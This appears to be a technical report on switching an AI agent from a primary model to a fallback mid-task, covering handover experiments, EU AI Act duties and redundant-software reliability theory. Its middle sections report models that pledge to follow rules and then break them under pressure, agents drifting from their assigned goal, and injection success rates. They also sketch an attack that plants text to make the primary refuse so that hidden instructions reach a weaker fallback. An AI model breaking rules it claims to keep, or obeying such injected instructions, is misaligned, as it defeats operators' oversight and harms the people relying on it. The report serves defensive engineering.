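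- On a test of whether one statement follows from another, a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found. It also changed about one answer in ten.

A prompt moved to another model therefore usually works less well than one tuned for that model, but it rarely makes results much worse on these tests. None of the tests involves a long job with real tools, and an average score can hide the effect of omitting one important instruction.

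A more capable model can score lower than a weaker one when both use a prompt tuned for the weaker model. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned for Google's Gemini Flash brought that model to 91% on a bracket-matching task. The larger Gemini Pro reached 80% with the same instructions, up from 72.5% without them.

The same prompt can work far worse on a weaker model. *AEGIS* (2025) tuned a prompt that tells a model how to spot prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The prompt caught 84% of attacks when run on GPT-4.1-mini, the model it was tuned for, and 15% on the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. It caught 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *AEGIS* didn't tune a separate prompt for the smaller models, so it isn't clear how much of the gap better wording could close. A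 team that switched from mini to nano without changing the prompt would lose most of this protection.

Standing rules can also affect models differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same workplace dilemmas, in which someone pressed them to break a rule. Each model did the test with and without a description of itself as a careful, rule-following assistant and a short memory of past occasions when it had resisted pressure. This material raised Google's Gemma4-31B's compliance with the rules from about 91% to 97%, but made no significant difference to GLM-5.3-Flash or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A team that had tested the material only on Gemma would have good evidence that it worked on that model, but no evidence that it would work on the other two.

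With the material in place, Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and GLM in 6.2%. A swap from Gemma to GLM would therefore roughly double violations, though compliance would fall by only about 3 points. GLM and DeepSeek differed by less than a point, so some swaps may be harmless in this respect.

### Assurance gaps: permissions and safety tests

An assurance gap exists when a team gives an agent permission to do something because the primary model passed tests, and the fallback inherits that permission without having passed them. This can happen without any fault in the harness, since the switch-control tool works equally well for either model.

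Asking the fallback whether it will follow the rules isn't a useful test. Before the dilemmas, Kang and colleagues asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model strongly committed to the rules in every run, including the runs where it then broke them. Adding a note that the underlying model had changed, with a reminder to stick to its principles, made no significant difference.

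A team might, for example, test the primary model's resistance to prompt injection and assume the fallback is equally resistant. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's tests of browser agents without additional safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The models come from different generations, so capability may not account for the whole difference.

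The gap between a model and its fallback can be small. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that they resisted attacks on agents about as well as Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback, although Mythos 5 had the best result to date on an injection test from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, a later model.

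Both models are permitted fallbacks for Fable 5.2. By default, Anthropic chooses between its recommended fallbacks based on the type of refusal. A team worried about injection could name Opus 5 instead.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. In the browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them. A team needs to check that the same safeguards cover the fallback model, particularly if it runs on a different provider.

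An attacker could also, in principle, exploit a system that switches models after a refusal. The attacker could plant text in a web page that makes the primary model refuse, followed by hidden instructions aimed at the weaker model that takes over. The fallback would then read the page while holding the primary's permissions.

One response is to give the fallback fewer permissions, for example by letting it read switch positions but not change them. The harness should enforce this when it runs tool calls, rather than by removing tools from the list the model receives. Fable 5.2 checks whether anything before its stored reasoning has changed, so the request will fail if the harness sends the shortened list when the job returns to Fable 5.2.

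### Recording which model answered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes evaluation software called Inspect that records model switches.

UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect records the use of a fallback model. For each reply, Inspect logs the model the tester requested, the model that answered and the number of requests the fallback handled. It also marks the point of the handover in the message and totals the fallbacks for the whole test task. Testers can then filter their results to find every task that a fallback model helped to complete.

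Inspect also records a fallback when Anthropic sends a later request straight to the fallback model, though the list of handovers is empty. No model refuses such a request, so a log of refusals would omit it. Without Inspect's record, an agent that had run on the weaker model for an hour could appear to have used it for only one reply.

The reason for a switch may be harder to find out. According to UK AISI, Anthropic doesn't report the type of refusal once a fallback has answered, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the marker between the two models' output includes it. One of these descriptions may be out of date, so a developer who needs the refusal type should test whether it is reported.

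Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own service. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. If no fallback model answers, a refused task usually scores zero, like a task the model tried and failed. Testers can configure Inspect to treat refusals as errors instead.

A company running a critical agent could adopt most of this design. In the power-line job, the log would name the model that issued each switch command, so an investigator could see whether the primary or the fallback had missed a source of power.

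### What EU law requires of a backup

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These include AI safety components in the electricity supply, so an agent like the one in the example could qualify if a European company used it. The article requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

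The word "may" leaves the method open, so a company could switch to a second model, stop the job safely or hand it to a person. The article doesn't specify what a backup must receive or how capable it must be.

Other parts of Article 15 are more relevant to a weaker fallback. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy. If a company measured that accuracy only on the primary model, the stated figure doesn't apply after a switch. The article also requires protection against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, so a fallback that is easier to hijack could be a legal problem as well as a technical one.

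As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company therefore has to check which timetable applies to its system.

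## Experiments in which one language model continues another's work

Researchers measure the effect of a switch by stopping a model partway through a task, giving its unfinished work to another model, and comparing the result with a run of the same task without a switch.

### Switching before the last turn

Khraishi and colleagues, a team at the bank NatWest, tried their last-turn switch on every ordered pairing of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They used 200 conversations from each of two tests:

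- Multi-IF is the three-turn test of accumulating instructions described earlier. A conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them by the third turn.
- CoQA asks ten questions in a row about a passage, which stays in the model's context throughout. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the wording of the last answer matches a reference answer.

The switch effect compares the second model's score after another model's turns with its score after its own:

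Δ(A→B) = average of [*s*(A→B) − *s*(B→B)]

Here *s* is the score for one conversation, model A wrote the early turns, and model B wrote the last one. A negative Δ means B did worse with A's turns than with its own. Both terms use the same conversations, so an unusually hard batch doesn't distort the result.

The switch effect ranged from −7.6 to +13.1 percentage points on Multi-IF and from −4.5 to +4.2 on CoQA. It was statistically significant at the 95% level for 18 of the 72 pairs on Multi-IF and 16 of the 72 on CoQA. If switching never made a difference, about 3.6 pairs on each test would reach significance by chance. Most of the significant effects are therefore probably real, but some may not be. The most extreme of 72 noisy estimates also tend to exaggerate the true effects.

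Of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF, 16 were improvements. In 13 of those, the model writing the last turn was GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored poorly alone and benefited from better earlier turns.

The CoQA results were more evenly split, with nine significant improvements and seven declines. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse after each of the eight other models' turns than after its own, although only three of these declines were significant. It could have checked the passage each time, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled instead of rereading the source. In the power-line job, a fallback that did this might accept the primary's list of power sources without checking it against the available network diagram.

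Switching within one model family kept the effects small on only one of the tests. Within the GPT-5 family, the effects on CoQA were between −0.5 and +1.3 points. But on Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when it continued from GPT-5.2's turns, and GPT-5.2 lost 4.5 points when it continued from GPT-5-mini's turns, though that loss was not significant at the 95% level. A fallback from the same family may also share more of the primary's errors.

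### Predicting the effect for a pair

Testing every pair becomes expensive as the number of models grows. Khraishi and colleagues therefore fitted a simpler model, in which each effect is a sum:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

The average effect across all pairs is μ. Relative to that average, the prefix influence α(A) is how much A's turns help or harm whichever model continues them, and the suffix susceptibility β(B) is how much B gains or loses from other models' turns. The remaining term, ε, is the effect specific to the pair.

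For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 continues GPT-5-nano's work on Multi-IF, the measured effect is −7.6 points. A least-squares fit to the published results predicts −4.6 points, the sum of an average effect of +2.0, a prefix influence of −2.6 for GPT-5-nano and a susceptibility of −4.0 for Haiku. The prediction has the right sign but underestimates the drop by 3 points.

Khraishi and colleagues' model explained 74% of the variance on Multi-IF and 70% on CoQA for pairs they had left out of the fit, which is good enough to pick out risky pairs for closer testing.

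It would be less useful for judging a fallback on a new kind of job, because susceptibility was barely correlated between the two tests (about 0.2), although prefix influence was moderately correlated (about 0.6). Haiku's susceptibility, for example, was 4 points below average on Multi-IF and almost 2 above on CoQA. A team can get a better estimate by replaying stored records of its own primary model's work through each candidate fallback, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend.

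### The drop an operator would see

The switch effect uses the wrong baseline for an operator whose primary has just failed. It compares the fallback after a handover with the fallback working alone, but the operator was relying on the primary. The difference can be large, as the scores for a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano show:

| Test | GPT-5-nano alone | Sonnet 4.5, then GPT-5-nano | Sonnet 4.5 alone |
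|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | 33.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| CoQA | 68.9 | 69.9 | 78.4 |

The switch effect is +13.1 points on Multi-IF, where the operator loses nothing, and +1.0 on CoQA, where the operator still loses 8.5 points. One possible reason is that Sonnet's earlier answers on Multi-IF gave GPT-5-nano a format to copy, whereas the last CoQA question required it to read the passage itself.

Even when a stronger model's earlier turns help a weaker model on Multi-IF, switching to the weaker model can still lower the score considerably. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 3.5 points higher after Sonnet's turns than after its own, but 8.6 points lower than Sonnet alone. These differences are rough, since each Multi-IF score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

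The fallback in this study wrote a single turn and had no tools. In the power-line job, the fallback would take over with five steps left, and a mistake in one step could affect the rest.

### Strong to weak during a coding job

*The Handoff Tax*, from a team at Amazon Web Services, comes closer to a real failover. Its agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests to check each repair. In its two pairings, Claude Opus 4.7 handed over to Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna.

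The team switched models at seven points. The latest was the median length of the stronger model's own runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The team counted only tasks still unfinished at the switch. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over the seven points.

| What the weaker model received | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weaker model alone) | 54.6 | 63.6 |
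| Files only | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Files and its own summary of the record | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files and the stronger model's summary | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Files and the full record | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| No switch (stronger model alone) | 75.8 | 85.8 |

With the full record, performance falls 10.2 points in the Claude pairing and 4.8 in the GPT pairing, but the fallback still does much better than it would from scratch. With only the files, performance falls another 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT, and both of these further drops are statistically significant. A fallback without the record also needs more steps, because it has to work out again what the stronger model had already found.

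Switching later didn't reliably reduce the loss. In the Claude pairing, the loss fell from 11.3 points for the three earliest switch points to 9.3 for the four later ones, but in the GPT pairing it rose from 3.7 to 5.8.

Task difficulty seems to matter more. When Opus handed over to Haiku, the loss was 7.6 points on easy tasks, 9.8 on medium ones and 22.9 on hard ones. The last figure comes from only about 27 tasks at each switch point, and the team ran each task once per arrangement. If that figure holds up, an average over easy tasks would badly understate the risk to long, hard ones, which are also the most exposed to an outage.

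### Jobs that depend on later information

A coding agent on SWE-bench has the whole problem statement from the start. *The Handoff Tax* also tested 535 tasks in which the requirements arrived one turn at a time. When Haiku took over from Opus on these tasks, it kept on average only 31% of Opus's advantage, probably because no model can solve such a task until the last requirement arrives, so the result depends mostly on the model working at that point.

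On the database tasks, Opus's early work did not help Haiku. Haiku solved 50.5% when it took over halfway and 51.4% when it worked alone, while Opus alone solved 72.0%. On tasks that required calling software functions, Luna did worse after taking over from Sol halfway (68.6%) than alone (73.3%), but the gap was only five tasks out of 105, so it could be chance.

Web research fell between the two, and Luna kept 57% of Sol's advantage. The power-line job is more like the tasks with late requirements, because the crew's test results and messages arrive after the switch. Good early work by the primary model may therefore protect the job less than the coding results suggest.

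A small model can also do worse when it continues a larger model's partial solution than when it works alone. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, had small models continue a larger model's working on 5,000 mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.8% alone but only 42.2% when it continued from an early point in Llama 3.1 70B's working. It did better than it had alone only when it received most of the working, solving 50.1%. Gemma 3 1B, by contrast, beat its solo score from every handover point when it continued Gemma 3 4B's working. The prompt for continuing a solution differed from the one for writing a whole solution, which may explain part of Llama's drop.

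*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found more favourable results on competition mathematics. Models that could keep reasoning often reached the right answer from another model's partial working that did not yet contain it.

### Tests of handover notes

In the coding results above, a summary did about as well as the full record. For the Claude pairing, Haiku's solve rate was 3 points higher with Opus's summary than with its own. But Opus could not write a summary during an outage, so the realistic choices are to pass on the full record, have the fallback summarise it, or have the primary keep notes as it works.

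KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested notes in more detail. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B on 75 coding tasks at up to three points each, such as just after its first edit or just after it responded to a failed test, which left 181 unfinished jobs. Three models then each continued every job four times, once each with the files alone, the full log, a free-form summary and a structured note, making 2,172 runs. The structured note had fixed fields for such things as changed files, test results, remaining doubts and changes that might need undoing.

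All three kinds of record saved effort. Compared with having only the files, they cut the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%. They had less effect on whether the model solved the task:

| Model taking over | Files only | Free-form summary | Structured note | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 49.2% |
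| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 49.2% |

The full log produced a significant gain for every model, but the notes did so only for Devstral, which had done worst with the files alone. The solve rates also overstate how well the handovers worked, because in 61 of the 181 jobs the code was already correct at the interruption and the next model only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 jobs that simply needed finishing, the models solved 14% to 24% with the files alone and 24% to 28% with whichever record gave each model its best result.

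Records of the first model's work helped most after a failed test. The files show the changed code, but not which test failed or why the first model made the change. Similarly, a fallback model can't tell from an open switch whether the crew has tested the line.

Fixed fields had no clear advantage over free text here, although they transferred far more reliably in Goyal and Ray's memory experiment. Goyal and Ray asked 160 detailed questions about each history. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 71% with the full history to 38% with its own free-text notes, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 91% to 47%. By contrast, a coding agent can often recover what the notes omit by reading the files, and the final tests don't check whether it knew everything in the record.

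The coding results may therefore make summaries look safer than they are. If a summary of the power-line job leaves out "treat the line as live", the fallback has no file in which to find that warning. A team can test for this by putting a few essential restrictions into sample records and checking whether each one appears in the summary and affects what the fallback does.

### Repeated switches and the return to the primary

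An agent can evidently switch models often during a coding job without disrupting it. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind the coding benchmark, changed its agent to pick one of two models at random for every step. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 together solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 and 33 alone. In a larger trial that alternated the two models, the agent solved 333 of 500 tasks, more than either model solved alone.

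Those two models were about equally good. When the stronger GPT-5-mini shared the work with GPT-5-nano, the agent solved 20 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 for GPT-5-mini alone and 16 for GPT-5-nano alone. GPT-5-mini took about half the steps, but the pair solved only 4 more tasks than GPT-5-nano, a quarter of GPT-5-mini's 16-task lead. That fraction is very uncertain with so few tasks. The pair possibly did poorly because either model could end the run, so GPT-5-nano could submit a bad repair before GPT-5-mini had a chance to fix it.

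Switching back to the primary model can also hurt performance. *The Handoff Tax* tested switches from a weaker model to a stronger one and found that the stronger model did better without the weaker model's full record. Sol solved 67.5% of tasks with Luna's full record and 79.7% with only Luna's files, compared with 83.7% when it did the whole task itself. Opus scored about 3 points higher without Haiku's record. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its score by only about 1 point.

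For Claude, discarding Haiku's work and starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing it. A restart cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, compared with $1.61 for continuing from the full record. In these tests, though, the weaker model had started the job. After a temporary cut-off, the primary model would return to a record it had partly written itself, so the penalty for continuing might be smaller.

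Neither remedy suits the power-line job. The company can't restart an isolation while a crew is attaching earthing cables. If it deletes the fallback's record, it also loses the crew's confirmations. Keeping the confirmed facts and dropping the fallback's commentary might work better, but *The Handoff Tax* did not test that.

### Rules and goals after a switch

Besides solving fewer tasks, a fallback could break rules that the primary kept. In their tests with workplace dilemmas, Kang and colleagues also ran each model twice in the same set-up to see how much its behaviour varied without a change of model.

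The repeat runs differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. The gap in compliance between Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.3-Flash was larger, at 3.3 points, and statistically significant. The 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was only just significant, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 5.3 points. Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

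Each model in this study began with a new dilemma rather than taking over a half-finished task, so the results show how models differ under the same standing instructions. A fallback model might be more careful if it saw a record of the primary model resisting pressure, or less careful if the record showed the primary giving way.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave after a bad example. The agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to put the environment first. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gave in to this pressure over 30 steps. Seven newer models kept almost entirely to the profit goal when they managed the fund from the start.

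The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognised the goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer version of the experiment, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

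Part of this drift may have been confusion about the task. In the longer version, many models invested new money correctly but kept the environmental shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. In the shorter one, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. A similar omission could easily occur in a real handover, because instructions written for a new job may not explain what to do with someone else's half-finished work.

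The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put a queue of patients in order, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The shorter investment test used a single drifted record, so the exact ranking of models may not hold for other records.

All the takeovers in this study went from a weaker model to a newer, generally stronger one, so they are better evidence about returning to the primary than about failing over from it. If the primary had kept to its goal, its earlier turns would give the fallback a good example, which might help it as Sonnet's turns helped GPT-5-nano follow instructions.

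### Measured and conjectured discontinuities

The strongest evidence is that the quality of finished work drops when a weaker model takes over a coding job. In the two pairings that *The Handoff Tax* tested, the drop was 5 to 10 points when the weaker model received the full record of the earlier work. There is also good evidence that a fallback wastes effort if it doesn't receive that record. Measured changes in instruction-following go in both directions and vary by pair. Differences in rule-breaking have been measured only between models that each started afresh, so any extra effect of a handover is conjecture.

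Three of the dangers in the power-line job are also still conjecture. In the coding experiments, the switch came after a completed step, with the result already in the record, so they can't show how often a fallback repeats an action after a cut-off mid-reply. Scoring covered only the final code, so an agent could have done something dangerous along the way and still passed. Because the agents worked on copies of software, the results don't show whether a fallback would ask a person before doing something it couldn't undo.

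A company could test all three in a simulator by cutting off the primary at random moments, including halfway through sending a clearance, and letting the fallback continue with the same tools and permissions. It would then count repeated messages, skipped checks and unsafe switch commands, and compare the totals with those from uninterrupted runs by each model.

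## The probability that primary and backup fail on the same task

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make flight-control software more reliable by running several separately written programs, much as they already fitted spare hardware. Spare parts mostly wear out at different times, so engineers could estimate the chance of a double failure by multiplying the failure rates. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this method usually underestimates the chance for programs, even if the programmers never communicate, because some tasks are harder than others.

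### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explain the effect with two similar coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplying gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the 0.6 condition is more likely to apply, so the other is more likely to land tails too.

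With software, the task takes the place of the condition. Programmers could write many different programs for the same job. The difficulty θ(*x*) of a task *x* is the proportion of all these possible programs that would fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen task with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.

Now choose two programs independently. On task *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all tasks gives:

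P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of task difficulty, which is zero if every task is equally hard and positive otherwise. If the first program fails, the probability that the second also fails is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Failures can be rare and still far from independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible tasks, one of which makes up 99% of the work and never causes a failure. The average program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because all the failures fall within the remaining 1% of the work.

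Adding more programs also helps less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, each program fails on 2 tasks in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion tasks. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed with the variation in task difficulty that the case assumes.

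Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure θ(*x*) on a real project, because that would require many independently written programs. θ(*x*) is easier to measure for language models, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) ran models 32 times on each of 100 command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts but never solved 8 of the tasks.

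Suppose a harness gave each task to GLM-5.2 and, if the attempt failed, started a fresh one with the same model. Both attempts would fail on at least 11% of tasks, because the 8 unsolved tasks account for 8% and repeat failures on the other 92 add at least 3 points. Multiplying the failure rates would predict only 7.4% (0.272²).

### Adding a weaker fallback

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, whereas a fallback model is usually weaker than the primary and may struggle with different things. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to systems built by different methods. Each system then has its own difficulty function:

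P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the failure rates of the primary and the fallback over all tasks, and their product is the probability that both fail on the same task if their failures are independent. The covariance is calculated from each system's failure probability on a task minus its own average. It is the product of these two differences, averaged over all tasks. The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

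Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are easy and 10% are hard, and that within each group the two models fail independently:

| Tasks | Share of work | Primary fails | Fallback fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 2.09% | 5.9% | 1.0% |

Multiplying the two models' overall failure rates gives 0.12%. The covariance adds 0.88 percentage points, for a total of 1.0%. In 100,000 tasks, both models would fail on about 1,000, compared with 123 if their failures were independent.

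The fallback fails on 5.9% of all tasks, but on about 48% of the tasks that the primary fails (1.0 ÷ 2.09). Hard tasks account for 96% of the primary's failures, and the fallback fails on half of all hard tasks.

The 48% could still be too low, because tasks within the hard group may also differ in difficulty. Suppose the primary never fails on half of them and fails on 40% of the rest, while the fallback fails on 10% of the first half and 90% of the second. The group's averages are still 20% and 50%, but the two models now fail together on 1.8% of all tasks, and the fallback fails on 86% of those the primary failed. Littlewood and colleagues expect differences of this kind within most groups. They therefore suggest that regulators accept no claim of a joint failure rate lower than the one given by a calculation like that in the table.

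Improving both models may not reduce joint failures much. If a team eliminated every failure on the easy tasks, the fallback's overall failure rate would drop from 5.9% to 5%, but both models would still fail together on 1.0% of tasks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. A team that tunes its primary and fallback on the same test cases could likewise make them less diverse.

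### When different tasks are hard for each system

Now suppose the tasks that are hard for the primary are easy for the fallback, and vice versa. On 10% of tasks, the primary fails 20% of the time and the fallback 1%. On another 10%, the primary fails 0.1% of the time and the fallback 50%. The remaining 80% are easy for both, with the same failure rates as before.

The overall failure rates are still 2.09% and 5.9%, but both models now fail together on about 26 tasks in 100,000. That is below the 123 expected if failures were independent, because the covariance is negative. The fallback fails on 1.2% of the tasks the primary failed.

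In practice, a team can't assume a negative correlation between its primary and backup. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written programs. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

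For language models, a team can measure the covariance by running each model many times on the same tasks, multiplying the two failure rates for each task, and comparing the average product with pA × pB. Overall scores aren't enough because they don't show which tasks each model fails. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, the small model Tmax-9B never solved 16 of the 100 tasks, and GLM-5.2 never solved 8. The probability that both fail on the same task depends heavily on whether those 16 include the 8.

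### How the cause of a cut-off selects the tasks

The joint failure rate describes a system in which the fallback attempts every task the primary fails. Many switches happen for other reasons, and the reason for the switch affects how many hard tasks the fallback receives. The table below applies the failure rates for easy and hard tasks from the first example to four situations, with the assumptions explained underneath.

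| Situation | Hard tasks among those switched | Primary's failure rate on them | Fallback's failure rate on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order, new jobs | 10% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Legal order, jobs in progress | 36% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Safeguard refusal | 31% | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| Poor output | 96% | 100% | 48% |

The timing of a legal order doesn't depend on what any agent is working on, so jobs that start afterwards are the usual mix of tasks, and the fallback fails at its usual rate of 5.9%. Its correlation with the primary doesn't matter for these jobs, because the primary never attempts them. The same is true of a retirement and of most outages.

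Jobs in progress when the order to switch arrives include a disproportionate share of long jobs, because a long job is more likely than a short one to be running at that moment. If hard jobs take five times as long as easy ones, they make up 36% of the jobs in progress. The fallback's failure rate on that mix is 18.5%, assuming it does as well on a job it takes over as on one it starts.

The fallback may also inherit the primary's mistakes in these jobs, such as the missed source of power in the power-line example. The relevant probability is then the chance that the fallback misses a source, given that the primary missed it. That chance could be much higher than the fallback's ordinary error rate if the source was hard to find, for example because it was a standby generator left off the usual diagram.

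Safeguard refusals depend on a task's content. The table assumes that the classifier flags 4% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, which triples the share of hard tasks among those flagged. In real systems, flagged tasks could be harder or easier than average, since a harmless file that triggers a classifier may belong to an easy task.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* illustrates how unusual the selected tasks are. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may hand over requests about offensive cybersecurity, a large fraction of biology that could be put to harmful use, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a narrow set of work on developing advanced language models. In Anthropic's apps, biology, chemistry and life sciences requests currently go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Neither fallback receives an ordinary mix of tasks, so a team would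 learn more by testing each on the kind of request it will receive than by comparing their general scores.

A switch triggered by poor output directly selects the tasks that the primary failed. It works like a recovery block, a program that checks its main routine's result and, if the result fails, restores the earlier state and tries an alternative. With the check assumed in the table, which catches every failure and raises no false alarms, the system fails on 1.0% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for the primary alone. If the check caught only 80% of the failures, the system would fail on 1.2%.

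Real checks can be much worse. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts at one task as successes, when only one had succeeded. It is also hard to find where a run went wrong, and if the harness restores a state from after the mistake, the fallback starts with the mistake already made. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested how well models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could identify the step at which an agent had failed. Accuracy was 63.2% on short scientific runs and at most 26.8% on long software engineering ones.

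Some services switch models for several reasons. OpenRouter, for example, switches by default after both outages, which mostly have little to do with the task, and refusals, which depend on it. In the worked example, if 80% of switches came from a legal order affecting new jobs and 20% from poor output, the fallback would fail on 14.3% of the tasks it received. That average would be misleading for both groups, so a team should log the cause of each switch and calculate a failure rate for each cause.

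The reason for the switch can change which fallback is best. Suppose another model fails on 20% of tasks, whether easy or hard. If the switch follows a legal order, this model would be a poor choice for new jobs, because it fails more than three times as often as the original fallback. But if the primary has just failed a task, this model is the better choice, because it would fail that task 20% of the time, compared with 48% for the original fallback. A harness with access to the reason for the switch could use a different model in each case.

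### A backup simple enough to have no faults

Another approach avoids the covariance. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex primary system paired with a backup so simple that it might have no dangerous faults. They call such a backup "possibly perfect".

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so that claim might be believable for it.

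Let pA be the probability that the primary fails on a randomly chosen task, and qB the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one task on which it would fail dangerously. If the primary succeeds or the backup is perfect, the pair is safe. The pair can fail only if the primary fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does. This gives:

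P(both fail) ≤ pA × qB

There is no covariance term because one probability is that the primary fails on a given task, and the other is that the backup contains a fault at all. If the primary fails, the task is probably hard, so a second complex system is more likely to fail on it too. But the task's difficulty doesn't affect whether the backup contains a fault.

The values of pA and qB are uncertain, and a reason to doubt one can also be a reason to doubt the other. If the primary fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements, a mistake that would affect the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability, *C*, that something common to both systems makes them fail together. The bound becomes approximately *C* + pA × qB. With their illustrative values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for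 qB, the pair fails on at most about 2 tasks in 100,000.

Half of that total comes from *C*, so improving either system would at most halve the bound. Littlewood and Rushby separately count the risk that the backup causes harm by acting when it shouldn't, such as by shutting down a healthy reactor.

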